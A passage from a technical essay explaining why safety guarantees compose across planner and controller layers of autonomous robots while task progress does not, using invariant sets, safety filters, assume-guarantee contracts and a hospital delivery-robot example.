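# Why safety composes across planner and controller layers but task progress does not

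## Planner, controller, and two kinds of requirement

A layered control architecture divides an autonomous machine's software into two layers. The upper layer, the planner, chooses what the machine should do next, such as which task to perform, which route to take or which point to head for. The lower layer, the controller, turns each request into motion and ultimately determines what the machine does. This division breaks one hard control problem into simpler ones. Ames, Moeller and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Layered Control Systems via Control Barrier Morphisms*, give the "planner-tracker" arrangement as the canonical example. The planner computes a reference on a simplified model of the machine, and the controller makes the real machine follow it. But a guarantee that holds on the simplified model may fail on the real machine, and nobody can tell whether it will by studying either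 layer alone.

A delivery robot has to bring a parcel down a hospital corridor to a dock. Its planner has a map and sends a new waypoint every second or so. Its controller reads the wheel sensors and a laser scanner many times a second, steers towards the current waypoint, and brakes when something gets too close. If the planner sends a waypoint on the far side of a wall, the controller drives towards the wall and stops short of it.

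The planner can be almost anything that outputs waypoints. It may be a search program, such as *db-LaCAM* (2025), which plans motions for many robots at once, or a learned policy, meaning a neural network that maps what the robot senses to the next waypoint. It may also be a language model. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on deploying language-model agents, puts a control layer at the bottom that makes the smallest change needed to make an unsafe command safe and leaves safe commands alone. Such planners seldom come with a proof of correctness. The case of interest is therefore an uncertified planner above a certified controller, meaning one with a stated guarantee that has been proved under stated assumptions.

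### Traces, safety and liveness

A trace is the full sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that one run of the system passes through. For the robot, a state might hold position, heading, speed, clock reading, and whether the robot is touching anything. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats every trace as infinite, repeating the last state forever if a run ends. A requirement, or property, is the set of acceptable traces. A system meets the requirement if every trace it can produce is in that set.

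Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished two kinds of property while looking for a way to verify programs that run several processes at once. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. People already proved that an ordinary program never stops with a wrong answer and that it does stop, and Lamport was generalising these two facts. He separated the two kinds because proving them takes quite different techniques. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, dates his rigorous definition of safety to 1984 and credits Alpern and Schneider with the definition of liveness a year later.

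Both definitions turn on what a finite beginning of a trace can reveal.

- P is a **safety property** if every trace outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. In symbols: if σ ∉ P, then there is an i such that, for every infinite sequence of states β, the first i states of σ followed by β give a trace outside P.
- P is a **liveness property** if every finite beginning still has some continuation that meets P. In symbols: for every finite sequence α there is an infinite sequence β with αβ ∈ P.

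Someone watching the robot can thus detect a safety violation when it occurs, but can never detect a liveness violation, however long they watch. A "continuation" here is any sequence of states, including ones the robot could not physically carry out. A robot lying at the bottom of a stairwell with a flat battery has not yet violated "eventually reach the dock", because some sequence of states leads from the stairwell to the dock. The definitions only classify requirements, and determining whether a particular robot can meet one is a separate and much harder problem.

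### Four requirements for the robot

"Never hit a wall" is a simple example of a safety property. Any trace that violates it contains a first state in which the robot hits a wall, and nothing the robot does afterwards can undo the violation.

"Eventually reach the dock" is a liveness property, because a robot that has wandered for an hour can still arrive. It is also an instance of **reachability**, the requirement that the system eventually enters a goal state. Owicki and Lamport, in *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, describe liveness in general as execution eventually reaching some desirable state. The 1985 definition also covers requirements such as that the robot returns to its charger infinitely often, or that every delivery request is followed by a delivery. Control engineers often have to relax the reachability requirement. Takayama, Iovine and colleagues (2026),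 in *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement*, require only that the system comes within a tolerance ε of its goal after some finite time and stays there, because a machine under constant disturbance cannot in general settle exactly on the goal.

Adding a deadline to "reach the dock", such as "within 60 seconds", formally makes it a safety property. Once the state includes the clock, if the clock passes 60 seconds and the robot has not docked, nothing it does afterward can satisfy the requirement. Classifying the requirement as safety gives the controller little help, though, because braking keeps the robot from hitting the wall but doesn't help it meet the deadline.

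Engineers call "reach the dock without hitting a wall" a **reach-avoid** requirement, meaning that the robot must reach a goal and never enter a forbidden state on the way. It combines a safety property, "no contact with a wall before the dock", with a liveness property, "eventually the dock". The combined requirement is not itself a safety property, because a robot that wanders forever without touching anything violates it at no identifiable moment. Nor is it a liveness property, because once the robot hits a wall on the way, nothing it does later can satisfy the requirement. Alpern and Schneider split a property of the same shape, called "Until", into the same two parts.

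They then prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let P be the robot's reach-avoid requirement, and let P̄ be the smallest safety property that contains it. P̄ consists of every trace that has no finite beginning incompatible with P. These are the traces with no wall contact before the dock. They include traces in which the robot touches nothing and never arrives, which make up P̄ − P. Let L be the set of all traces outside P̄ − P, so that the intersection of L and P̄ is P. L is also a liveness property. If some finite beginning had no continuation in L, all its continuations would lie in P̄ − P. They would then be outside P, so the beginning would be incompatible with P. But P̄ contains no trace with such a beginning, which is a contradiction.

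For the robot, L is "eventually reach the dock or hit a wall". This is weaker than the obvious "eventually reach the dock", but combined with P̄ it gives the same requirement. A requirement can therefore have more than one such split, and the theorem guarantees only that at least one exists. It doesn't specify which layer of a machine can deliver which part. Takayama and colleagues design their two-layer system so that the controller enforces the safety part and both layers share the liveness part.

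### Deadlock and livelock

A robot can satisfy its safety requirement forever and still fail at its task. In a **deadlock**, the system stays still forever without having reached its goal. Suppose someone has closed a fire door that is missing from the planner's map. The planner sends a waypoint behind the door, the controller stops the robot in front of the door, and the planner sends the same waypoint again. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2025), a survey, describes deadlock as the robots' states converging to an undesirable equilibrium, which causes the robots to stall.

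In a **livelock**, the system keeps acting forever without getting nearer to the goal. Suppose a pallet is in the middle of the corridor. The controller swerves left to avoid it, and from the new position the planner calculates that the right-hand route is shorter and sends a waypoint on that side. The controller turns right, meets the pallet again and swerves back, and the robot repeats this cycle without ever delivering the parcel.

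Livelock is not always so regular. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a thesis, distinguishes livelock from oscillation because robots can perform one avoidance manoeuvre after another without ever returning to an earlier state. This can make livelock hard to detect, since a robot may return to the same spot with a different heading, and a planner that compares whole states will count that state as new. *db-LaCAM* therefore tracks an estimate of how far each robot is from its goal, and treats the robot as livelocked when the changes in that estimate alternate between positive and negative. The test is useful but can be wrong, because no finite trace proves that a robot will never arrive.

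Computer scientists use the word "deadlock" slightly differently, and the difference affects the classification. Alpern and Schneider list freedom from deadlock among the safety properties. In a concurrent program, deadlock is a state in which each process is waiting for another and none can move, so a finite beginning of the trace is enough to show it. But a different waypoint would free the robot at the fire door. However long it has stood there, the trace so far is compatible with its arriving later. If deadlock means standing still for ever short of the goal, freedom from deadlock is a liveness property.

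### Contracts and composition

No controller can keep a robot off the walls on a floor covered in oil. An **assume-guarantee contract** states the conditions under which a component must work. It is a pair (A, G), and a component satisfies it if G holds whenever the component's surroundings satisfy A. The contract requires nothing of the component when A fails. Takayama and colleagues write this as an implication over trajectories: for every input w and state trajectory x that the component can produce, if w ∈ A then (w, x) ∈ G.

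A is an assumption about the surroundings and cannot constrain them, as Abadi and Lamport insist in *Composing Specifications*. In their keyboard example, a system can assume that the user never presses two keys at once. It then has to behave properly only when the user complies, but it cannot prevent the user from pressing both keys.

The robot's controller might have a contract guaranteeing that the robot never drives into a wall or a person, assuming that the floor gives at least a certain friction and that people walk no faster than a certain speed. The planner's contract might guarantee that the waypoints lead to the dock, assuming that the controller brings the robot within ten centimetres of each waypoint before the next one is due. The planner's assumption is therefore about the controller, while the controller's assumptions, at least for safety, are about floors and people.

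A guarantee for the whole system **composes** when it follows from guarantees that engineers have proved for each layer separately. They then only need to check that the layers' contracts fit, without a new proof about the two layers running together. According to Abadi and Lamport, this fit requires that each component satisfy its own contract, that the components' guarantees together imply the guarantee for the whole system, and that each component's assumption follow from what the outside world provides plus what the other components guarantee. They point out that this reasoning is circular, since each component may rely on the other, and that it is not always valid. Its validity depends on the kind of property that the contracts assume and guarantee.

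Ames and colleagues prove that a layered system is safe when each layer has its own safety certificate, but even this result requires the certificates to satisfy compatibility conditions with each other.

### The claim, with its quantifiers

The asymmetry between safety and progress (the general word for reaching goals or completing tasks) lies in what comes after "for every".

- **Safety.** There can be a controller such that, for every planner, every disturbance within stated bounds and every permitted starting state, the trace never enters a forbidden state.
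- **Progress.** A controller that carries out safe requests cannot in general give the same guarantee for reaching the goal. What engineers can prove has the form: for every planner *that meets further conditions*, every disturbance within the bounds and every permitted starting state, the trace reaches the goal.

In the safety statement, the controller comes before the planner, so the engineers who certify the controller don't need to know anything about the planner. The hospital can change the planner from a search program to a language model, and the safety proof still holds.

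A very simple planner shows that the corresponding statement about progress is false. Suppose the planner always sends the robot's current position as the next waypoint. Each request is safe and the controller carries it out, so the robot hits nothing, but it never leaves its starting place. A controller could avoid this by ignoring the planner's waypoints and driving to the dock by itself, but it would then need the map and the destination, and would be doing the planner's job.

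Lamport's 1977 paper contains a version of the asymmetry. One process puts messages into a buffer of limited size, another takes them out, and an arbitrary choice decides which of the two runs at each step. Lamport proves that the first process never writes to a full buffer and the second never reads from an empty one, whatever the sequence of choices, even if the same process runs every time. He notes that liveness requires ruling out sequences in which only one process runs. If only the writing process runs, it fills the buffer and then checks forever whether there is room. The choice of which process runs next corresponds to the planner. Safety holds for every sequence of choices, but liveness holds only if both processes keep getting turns.

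Takayama and colleagues write that, for planners and controllers, "safety is unilateral" and "liveness is bilateral", and the proof of their main theorem has the same asymmetry. The safety half assumes a safe starting state, bounded disturbances and a controller that satisfies its contract. The progress half also needs a planner that satisfies its own contract and finds a feasible plan at every step. It also requires the controller to track accurately enough for the planner's model to stay valid, and the interval between waypoints to be at least as long as the controller takes to settle.

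The controller's contract, as written, assumes for both safety and tracking that successive references from the planner differ by no more than a fixed amount. Read strictly, the contract alone covers only planners that respect this limit. The claim that safety holds "for every planner" depends on a reference governor inside the controller, which slows or freezes the incoming reference whenever following it would use up the safety margin, whatever the planner has requested.

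Other designs make weaker claims. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, the bottom layer's guarantee against collisions holds only if the layer above it keeps the speed within a limit.

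## How a controller keeps a system safe under any planner

A controller that blocks only actions ending in a collision will intervene too late. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, give the example of a car that has not hit anything but is already going too fast to brake for the obstacle ahead. They call the set of states from which an unsafe state is eventually unavoidable the losing set. The controller has to keep the system out of both the losing set and the forbidden states.

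Engineers keep a system safe under any planner by using an **invariant set**, a set of states that the controller can always keep the system inside, despite the allowed disturbances. From every state in the set, at least one action keeps the system inside, although other actions can still take it out. The component that uses the set is a **safety filter**. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a fallback policy that keeps the system in the set, a monitor that decides whether a proposed action is safe, and an intervention scheme that overrides unsafe actions.

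### The argument, step by step

At decision t, the system is in state sₜ, the planner requests rₜ, and the controller carries out some action aₜ. The next state is f(sₜ, aₜ, dₜ), where dₜ is a disturbance such as a slippery patch or an error in the model. Let I be the invariant set. The argument has three premises.

1. The system starts in I, and I contains no forbidden state.
2. Every state s in I has a safe action b(s) that leads to another state in I, whatever disturbance within the stated bounds occurs.
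3. The controller carries out the request rₜ if every state it could lead to lies in I. Otherwise it carries out b(sₜ).

Suppose sₜ is in I. If the controller passes the request, sₜ₊₁ is in I because the controller checked that it would be. If the controller refuses, sₜ₊₁ is in I by the second premise. Since s₀ is in I, every later state is also in I by induction, and none of these states is forbidden. If the machine moves between decisions, the check must also cover the states it passes through.

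The planner's only role in the argument is to supply rₜ, and the two cases cover every value rₜ can have, so the argument needs no premise about the planner. It holds even if the planner chooses at random or was written by an adversary who has read the controller's source code.

A safety filter offers more than an ordinary assume-guarantee contract because it enforces the contract's assumption itself. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, write the induction step for a machine with inputs as φ(s) ∧ α(i) ⇒ φ(u(s, i)), which means that if the state s is safe and the input i meets the assumption α, then the next state u(s, i) is safe. Normally, something outside the machine has to ensure that α holds. The filter instead tests each input and stops any that violates α from reaching the motors.

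Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, state the argument for a robot that cannot observe its state directly and must rely on everything it has sensed so far. They also spell out an assumption they find only implicit in an earlier version of the theorem. Any action that passes the check must lead to a situation in which the fallback would also pass. Otherwise the monitor could approve a step into a state that is actually safe but where it rejects every action, including the fallback, and the induction would stop there.

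Reinforcement learning is a hard test of the "any planner" claim, because a program that learns by trial and error tries many bad actions and keeps changing its policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter keeps the system in the invariant set for any sequence of policies that any learning algorithm produces. The filter allows an action if and only if all its possible results stay in the largest invariant set. The paper reports no safety violations during training on simulated tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark.

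The same argument works for requirements about the order of events, such as "do not enter the surgical wing before passing the disinfection station". *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) replaces states with finite prefixes of traces, and treats a prefix as a failure if the system cannot continue it in any way that meets the requirement. The filter then keeps the requirement satisfiable under any planner. The theorem has the extra condition that keeping a requirement satisfiable forever must be enough to satisfy it. Safety properties meet this condition by definition.

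### A robot braking for a wall

The hospital's delivery robot drives towards a wall at 2 m/s. It can brake at 2 m/s², and the controller makes a decision every 0.5 seconds. A robot with speed v and braking deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, which here is 4/4 = 1 m. Let I be the set of states in which the distance to the wall is at least the stopping distance.

The robot is 2.5 m from the wall when the planner requests that it keep cruising. Cruising for the half second until the next decision will leave 1.5 m, and the robot needs 1 m to stop, so the controller carries out the request. At the next decision, the planner makes the same request. Cruising would now leave only 0.5 m, which is too short to stop in, so the controller rejects the request and brakes.

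The second request would have put the robot in the losing set without itself causing a collision. Half a second later, the robot would still have been half a metre from the wall, but moving too fast to stop before hitting it.

After half a second of braking, the robot has travelled another 0.75 m and slowed to 1 m/s. It is 0.75 m from the wall and needs 0.25 m to stop. If the planner requests full speed again and the robot accelerates at 2 m/s², it will hit the wall at 2 m/s. The controller therefore rejects the request again, and the robot stops 0.5 m from the wall. The controller may let the robot move slowly closer later, but it only passes requests that leave room to stop.

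Braking works as the safe action throughout I because it reduces the distance to the wall and the stopping distance at the same rate. I is the set where h ≥ 0, with h = x − v²/2b and x the distance to the wall. Under full braking, x and v²/2b both fall at the rate v, so h stays constant. Wang and colleagues give the general test for continuous time, which goes back to a theorem by Nagumo. If h is smooth and its gradient doesn't vanish where h = 0, the set is invariant exactly when every state on its boundary has some control under which h does not decrease. Engineers therefore need to check only the boundary rather than every possible path.

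The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that continuous-time guarantees do not automatically carry over to a controller that acts at intervals. When the robot is 1.5 m from the wall, h is 0.5 m, so a controller that checked only the current value of h would let the robot cruise. At the next decision h would be −0.5 m, so the controller has to check h one full interval ahead.

A planner may also ask the robot to speed up. If the robot accelerates at a rate A for an interval ε, it covers εv + Aε²/2 and then has to stop from the speed v + Aε. The room it needs is therefore

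v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

At 2 m/s, with A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.5 s, this comes to 3.5 m. At a distance of 2.5 m, the controller allows a request to cruise but refuses a request to accelerate. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) uses this principle to prove a one-dimensional robot safe. The robot must be able to stop completely at all times, allowing for the worst case of acceleration, travel and braking.

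*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extends such proofs to robots that steer in two dimensions, and uses a theorem prover to check them. Its notation represents "any planner" with a command that gives the acceleration an arbitrary value, followed by a test that discards values outside the limits. A proof about this program covers every way of choosing the acceleration, so engineers can later switch to a better algorithm without necessarily repeating the proof.

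For the robot and the wall, I follows from school mechanics. For most machines, finding it is the hard part. Kresse and colleagues note that computing losing sets exactly is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. According to *Physical AI*, methods that calculate the set on a grid need exponentially more computation as the number of state variables grows. The proof doesn't need the largest invariant set, though. A smaller one works just as well for safety, but the controller refuses more requests.

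The filter in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) needs only a small invariant set, which many robots can reach by slowing down. It always keeps a sequence of future inputs that brings the system into this set. At each step, the filter either finds a new sequence that begins with the planner's input or keeps following the old one, which it can extend because the set is invariant. The proof is again an induction over time, starting from a first decision at which the filter did not have to intervene.

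Filters also differ in how they correct a request. Some switch to a backup controller, while those based on control barrier functions choose the safe action closest to the request. Takayama and colleagues' reference governor corrects the waypoint before the tracking controller receives it. The induction holds for all of these methods as long as the corrected action stays in the set.

### What "any planner" takes for granted

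The argument holds for any requests the planner makes, provided that requests are its only influence on the system. The controller must therefore have final authority over the motors. If the planner has a second connection to them, or a maintenance mode that skips the check, the third premise is false.

Computer security has long used this arrangement in the security kernel, a small component that guarantees the security of a whole system. In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) concluded that a kernel can also help with safety by ruling out certain "faults of commission", in which a system does something harmful rather than failing to do something. In *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, Wika and Knight describe a kernel that enforces safety policies independently of the application programs, so engineers can verify properties of the small kernel instead of a large body of application software.

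The planner must also be unable to change the controller's settings or its safe set. If it could overwrite the robot's braking value with 20 m/s², the controller would calculate a stopping distance of 10 cm and approve requests that drive the robot into the wall, even though its check works correctly. When planner and controller share a computer, this kind of interference can happen by accident. Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems*, explains that a faulty process can write into other processes' memory, corrupt the processor's state, or take up so much processor time that they cannot run. Aircraft engineers counter this with partitioning, which protects programs on shared hardware from one another as if each had its own. Partitioning has limits, since programs that share no memory may still share a power supply. *Physical AI* describes a system called CREATE that shows how voltage problems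 can flip bits and threaten safety even in otherwise isolated components.

The controller also needs the robot's position, or at least a limit on how wrong its estimate may be. Mitsch and colleagues prove that their robots remain safe with sensor errors as long as the errors have a known bound. If the laser scanner can be off by 10 cm, the controller has to subtract 10 cm from every reading. Delay also causes error. If the reading is 0.3 seconds old and the robot is moving at 2 m/s, the robot is 0.6 m nearer the wall than the controller calculates. Suppose the controller passes a request to cruise at a reading of 2.5 m, when the true distance is 1.9 m. By the next decision, the true distance is 0.9 m. The controller rejects the request and brakes, but the robot still hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s.

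Finally, disturbances must stay within the bounds the engineers assumed. On an oily floor that halves the braking to 1 m/s², the robot still starts braking 1.5 m from the wall, but it needs 2 m to stop and hits the wall at 1 m/s. For people, the relevant bound is their walking speed. Suppose someone may walk towards the robot at up to 1.5 m/s. Accepting a request to cruise commits the robot to half a second of cruising and a second of braking, during which the robot travels 2 m and the person can cover 2.25 m. The controller should refuse the request unless the person is at least 4.25 m away. At that distance the robot will have stopped before any contact, though the person may still walk into it.

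Borquez and Fisac used a simulated car race to test what happens when this condition holds and when it fails. They trained a driving policy on tracks with gentle left-hand corners, then ran it on harder tracks with sharp corners and right turns. Without a filter, it crashed in 45 of 60 laps. With either a cautious or a permissive filter, it had no crashes in 60 laps, even though the policy was poorly suited to these tracks. They then lowered the friction between tyres and road from 1.05 to 0.6 without changing the filter's model. The car now crashed in 10 of 60 laps with the permissive filter. It still completed all 60 with the cautious filter, because that filter's extra margin happened to be large enough. The safety guarantee no longer applied to either filter, because the model didn't match the road, regardless of how the policy behaved.

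The paper uses "operational design domain" to mean the conditions under which a filter's assumptions hold, and notes that a deployed system generally cannot tell when it has left that domain. The guarantee of safety under any planner therefore holds only within the domain, and an engineer who wants to rely on it has to establish by other means that the robot is still inside.

### Filters that conflict

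A certified controller often has to meet several safety requirements. A self-driving car, for example, might have one filter that keeps it at least 10 m behind the car in front and another that keeps it at least 10 m ahead of the car behind. Each filter has a safe action available, braking for the first and accelerating for the second. But once the gap between the other two cars falls below 20 m (ignoring the car's own length), no position satisfies both filters.

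Connecting the filters in series doesn't help, because only one of them can be last. If the rear filter comes second, it can override the front filter's braking, so the front filter no longer has the final authority that its proof requires.

*Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (2023) points out that each constraint may be satisfiable by some input even when no single input satisfies them all. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) gives the exact condition for compatibility when the constraints are linear in the input. Each constraint has the form cᵢ + dᵢ·u ≥ 0, where u is the input. The constraints are compatible if and only if every set of positive weights λᵢ that makes the weighted dᵢ sum to zero also makes the weighted cᵢ sum to at least zero. In the car example, suppose the front filter requires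 an acceleration of at most p, so p − u ≥ 0, and the rear filter requires at least q, so u − q ≥ 0. Equal weights cancel u and leave p − q ≥ 0, so the filters are compatible exactly when p is at least q. This is obvious for the car, but much less so for a system with six constraints and four motors.

Even compatible constraints can fail when the machine's strength is limited. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) has a vehicle between two walls a distance W apart. With sideways position p, sideways speed v, sideways acceleration u and a tuning constant κ, the walls impose

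u + 2κv + κ²p ≥ 0 and −u − 2κv + κ²(W − p) ≥ 0.

Adding them gives κ²W ≥ 0, which is always true, so some acceleration always satisfies both, but the vehicle may be unable to produce it. In the example, the controller starts with κ = 4 and reaches a state with no feasible action. Changing κ to 8 at that moment restores feasibility only for a while, and in some states even maximum braking is not enough. The controller can avoid such states by keeping the vehicle, from the start, in a single invariant set that accounts for both walls and the limited acceleration.

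The second premise of the argument requires one safe action that keeps the system in one set. Two separate proofs do not provide this, because each has its own set and its own safe action. For the car in traffic, a joint set may not exist, since the driver behind can close the gap at will. Unless engineers assume something about that driver, they have to decide which distance the car should give up first.

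Wang, Leung and Pavone (2020), in *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions*, describe the extreme case of a car boxed in by others. If those cars behave adversarially, no controller can prevent a collision. They conclude that the planner should help by avoiding such positions. Their controller looks for an action that is safe with respect to every threatening car. If none exists, it accepts the smallest safety violation it can find, spread evenly over the cars.

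They tested this in simulated highway traffic, with 20 episodes of 30 seconds for each design. An ordinary planner without a safety controller kept at least three seconds from a collision in only 50% of samples. Adding the safety controller raised this to 99.9%, whether or not the planner's objective included the controller's measure of danger. Including that measure gave the planner foresight, which reduced how often the controller intervened from 63% of samples to 18%. On this evidence, the controller provided most of the safety without help from the planner. But the simulated drivers followed standard traffic models and were not trying to box anyone in, so the experiment provides little evidence about the situation in which the planner's help would matter most.

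### Small risks over many steps

The induction guarantees safety only if the controller is certain to keep the system safe at every step. If it does so with probability 0.9999 at each step, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one failure in 10,000 steps is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. At one decision every half second, the delivery robot takes 10,000 steps in about 83 minutes.

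To keep the risk over those 83 minutes below 1%, the risk per step has to be below about one in a million. A robot that runs forever with any constant risk per step above zero will fail at some point with probability 1. These figures assume that failures are independent. If failures come from a persistent cause, such as a badly calibrated scanner, they will cluster in a few robots and the rest may run for years.

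Oh and colleagues build their theory around this distinction. They require the probability of ever entering a forbidden state to be exactly zero, whereas a common approach in safe reinforcement learning limits only expected harm, which still permits a rare catastrophe on an individual run. Meeting their requirement depends on the assumed bounds on disturbances. A proof that covers every disturbance up to a certain size guarantees zero risk per step within that limit, but larger disturbances can occur, and someone has to estimate how often. The 63% calculation then applies to that estimate.

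### Hazards that only the planner can detect

The delivery robot's controller works with distances from a laser scanner. It can stop the robot short of an object, but it cannot distinguish a cardboard box from an oxygen cylinder or detect that the parcel contains the wrong patient's medicine. A planner with a camera and a language model might be able to. These hazards depend on what things are and whom they could hurt, which the controller's state does not include. A trace in which the robot delivers the wrong medicine without touching a wall therefore meets the controller's definition of safety.

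*Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes an imagined dialogue in which an AI assistant should specify that a bowl be microwave-safe. If the assistant left this out, no limit on speed or force would catch the omission, because nothing in the example moves. The paper proposes to extend safety filters to such cases by building them on the internal representations of generative AI systems, so that a filter could predict where a conversation is heading and change the wording in time.

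Engineers could give the controller this information, for example by having the planner label objects as fragile or dangerous. The controller could then keep two metres away from anything labelled as an oxygen cylinder. But for this hazard, the guarantee would then hold only for planners that label cylinders correctly, not for every planner. Engineers could instead put a separate recogniser inside the controller, but they would have to prove how often it errs, which is far harder than proving that a robot can brake. A cruder option is to treat every object as an oxygen cylinder. This preserves the guarantee, but the robot would also have to keep two metres away from harmless objects such as cardboard boxes.

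### When standing still is dangerous

Stopping is the safe action in the braking example because a robot at rest will never hit a wall. In other settings, stopping can be dangerous. Wang, Leung and Pavone mention a self-driving car whose safety controller stops it abruptly on a highway, causing a rear-end collision.

Mitsch and colleagues distinguish several meanings of "safe" for a robot among moving obstacles. Under passive safety, the robot is standing still whenever a collision happens. They note that this allows a robot to "go kamikaze" by stopping where an approaching vehicle can no longer avoid it. Passive friendly safety also requires the robot to leave others enough room to avoid a collision. Proving it requires further assuming a minimum braking power and a maximum reaction time for the others. Passive orientation safety is for robots with limited sensor coverage. Such a robot may,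 for example, be responsible for obstacles in front of and beside it but not for those that hit it from behind.

The induction still works for whatever set of forbidden states the engineers choose, but a more demanding set can make a simple action like braking unsafe. Suppose the hospital forbids the robot to stand in the doorway of the emergency department for more than ten seconds. This rule, like any deadline, is formally a safety property. Braking in the doorway no longer keeps the robot safe forever, so the controller must let the robot enter only if it is certain to get out in time. That requires a way through or back that nobody can block, and the controller must be able to drive the robot along it without the planner's help. The controller therefore takes over a small part of the planner's job, and in an aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air, it must take over much more.

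### Rushby's objection

In *Composing Safe Systems*, Rushby doubts that engineers can establish safety component by component. He thinks reasoning from the parts to the whole works well for properties that should hold "most of the time", but much less well for those that must hold "all the time". When a property of the second kind fails, investigators generally find an unexpected interaction among components. He says this is why aviation regulators certify whole aircraft and engines rather than their components. Most notions of safety, he writes, emerge from the interactions of many components, and no individual component can ensure them.

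He divides the unexpected interactions into two classes. Some occur along paths that nobody knew existed, and partitioning can close many of these paths. The rest are unexpected behaviour along known paths, which is harder to exclude.

His example of the second class is a self-checking pair, a common protection against hardware faults. Two identical processors receive the same input and perform the same calculation. A checker passes the result on if the two agree, and otherwise reports a fault. Rushby used an automated tool to search for cases in which the pair would deliver a wrong result. In one of them, both processors and the checker work perfectly, but the part that distributes the input, which may be no more than a solder joint between two wires, sends a different wrong value to each processor. Both values happen to produce the same answer, so the checker passes it on. A proof that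 the checker compares two numbers correctly would never have revealed this problem. Once found, it is easy to fix by having the processors send the checker their inputs as well as their results.

The same objection applies to a certified controller, which is also a simple component with a proof and depends on sensors, clocks, wiring and brakes that other people designed. The invariance theorem guarantees only one modelled property, that the state stays in I, and only if its stated premises hold. An unexpected interaction that leads to a crash must have made one of those premises false, perhaps by delaying a sensor reading or letting the planner bypass the check. If all the premises hold and someone is still harmed, the harm lies outside the property that the engineers modelled.

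The reply is logically correct, but it doesn't answer most of Rushby's argument, because it leaves open whether the premises hold in a given hospital and whether I excludes everything that matters there. Mitsch and colleagues likewise say of their own proofs that formal verification covers every possible run of the model but cannot show that the model is realistic.

A safety filter can also create a hazard outside the property it enforces. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) studies systems whose safety constraint involves only part of the state. It shows that a filter can satisfy its constraint while driving the remaining variables towards infinity, even when they would have stayed bounded without the filter. It also derives conditions under which the whole state stays bounded. An engineer who has proved that a robot never touches the wall therefore still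 has to check how the filter's corrections affect the rest of the robot's state.

Some differences between the model and the real machine can be detected while the machine runs. Mitsch and colleagues turn their proofs into monitors that check at runtime whether the robot still behaves as the model assumes. Rushby values monitors and similar wrappers, but notes that they turn a malfunction into a loss of function. An aircraft often copes well with that because it has many layers of redundancy, so another subsystem can take over from the one that shut down. If the hospital has only one delivery robot, the parcel goes undelivered when that robot stops.

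## Why the same method does not make the system reach its goal

A robot can also fail to deliver its parcel without stopping. Suppose the hospital's map has only four places: a start, a goal, a waiting bay and a pit. From the start, the planner can send the robot to the goal, the bay or the pit. From the bay, the robot can only go back to the start. Once it reaches the goal or the pit, it stays there.

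The start, the bay and the goal form an invariant set, because each has a move that leads to one of the three. A safety filter for this map refuses the move into the pit and passes all other requests. The same induction that proves the braking robot never hits the wall also proves that this robot never falls into the pit, whatever the planner requests.

But the planner may send the robot back and forth between the start and the bay forever. Each request is safe, so the filter passes them all. The robot stays within two moves of the goal but never reaches it. This is a livelock, and it happens even though the filter works correctly.

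A stricter filter that also keeps the goal within reach still does not make the system reach it. Suppose the map has a storeroom whose door locks behind the robot. The robot would be safe inside but could never reach the goal, so an engineer might want the filter to block that move too. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) build shields of this kind in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*. An engineer specifies what the shield may assume about the environment and what the system must guarantee, including liveness goals, which are conditions that must hold infinitely often. A program then computes the winning region, the states from which the system can meet its guarantees whatever the environment does within the assumptions. The shield blocks an action only if the action would break a safety rule or take the system out of this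 region. The paper proves that the liveness goals remain achievable from every state the system visits, but states that the shield does not enforce them.

This restraint is deliberate, because it leaves the learning program free to optimize its own reward. In the paper's example of a mine pump, the shield requires pumping when the water is high and forbids it when there is methane. At other times the program decides when to pump, which is useful if prices vary.

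On the hospital map, such a shield would block the pit and the storeroom, but the planner could still alternate between the start and the bay forever. The shield maintains the condition "the robot can still reach the goal". Like "the robot is not in the pit", this is a condition on the current state, so induction over time can show that it always holds. It holds at every step of this alternation, even though the robot never reaches the goal.

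### Fixed points and ranks

Engineers can use the same operation to compute both the safe states and the states from which the robot can reach the goal. The operation, CPre, takes a set of states X and returns the states in which the system has an action whose every possible result lies in X. Here the system is the planner and controller acting together against disturbances. *Safety-Guarantee Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Roy, Tabuada and Majumdar, 2010) applies this operation repeatedly to solve both problems.

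The computation for safety begins with every state that is not forbidden, and deletes states:

X₀ = all permitted states, Xᵢ₊₁ = Xᵢ ∩ CPre(Xᵢ).

Each round deletes the states from which the system cannot be sure of staying in the set. When a round deletes nothing, the remaining states form the **greatest fixed point**, the largest set of permitted states that the system can stay inside. On the four-place map, the first round deletes nothing. If the map also had a slope that led only into the pit, the first round would delete the slope.

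The computation for the goal begins with the goal alone, and adds states:

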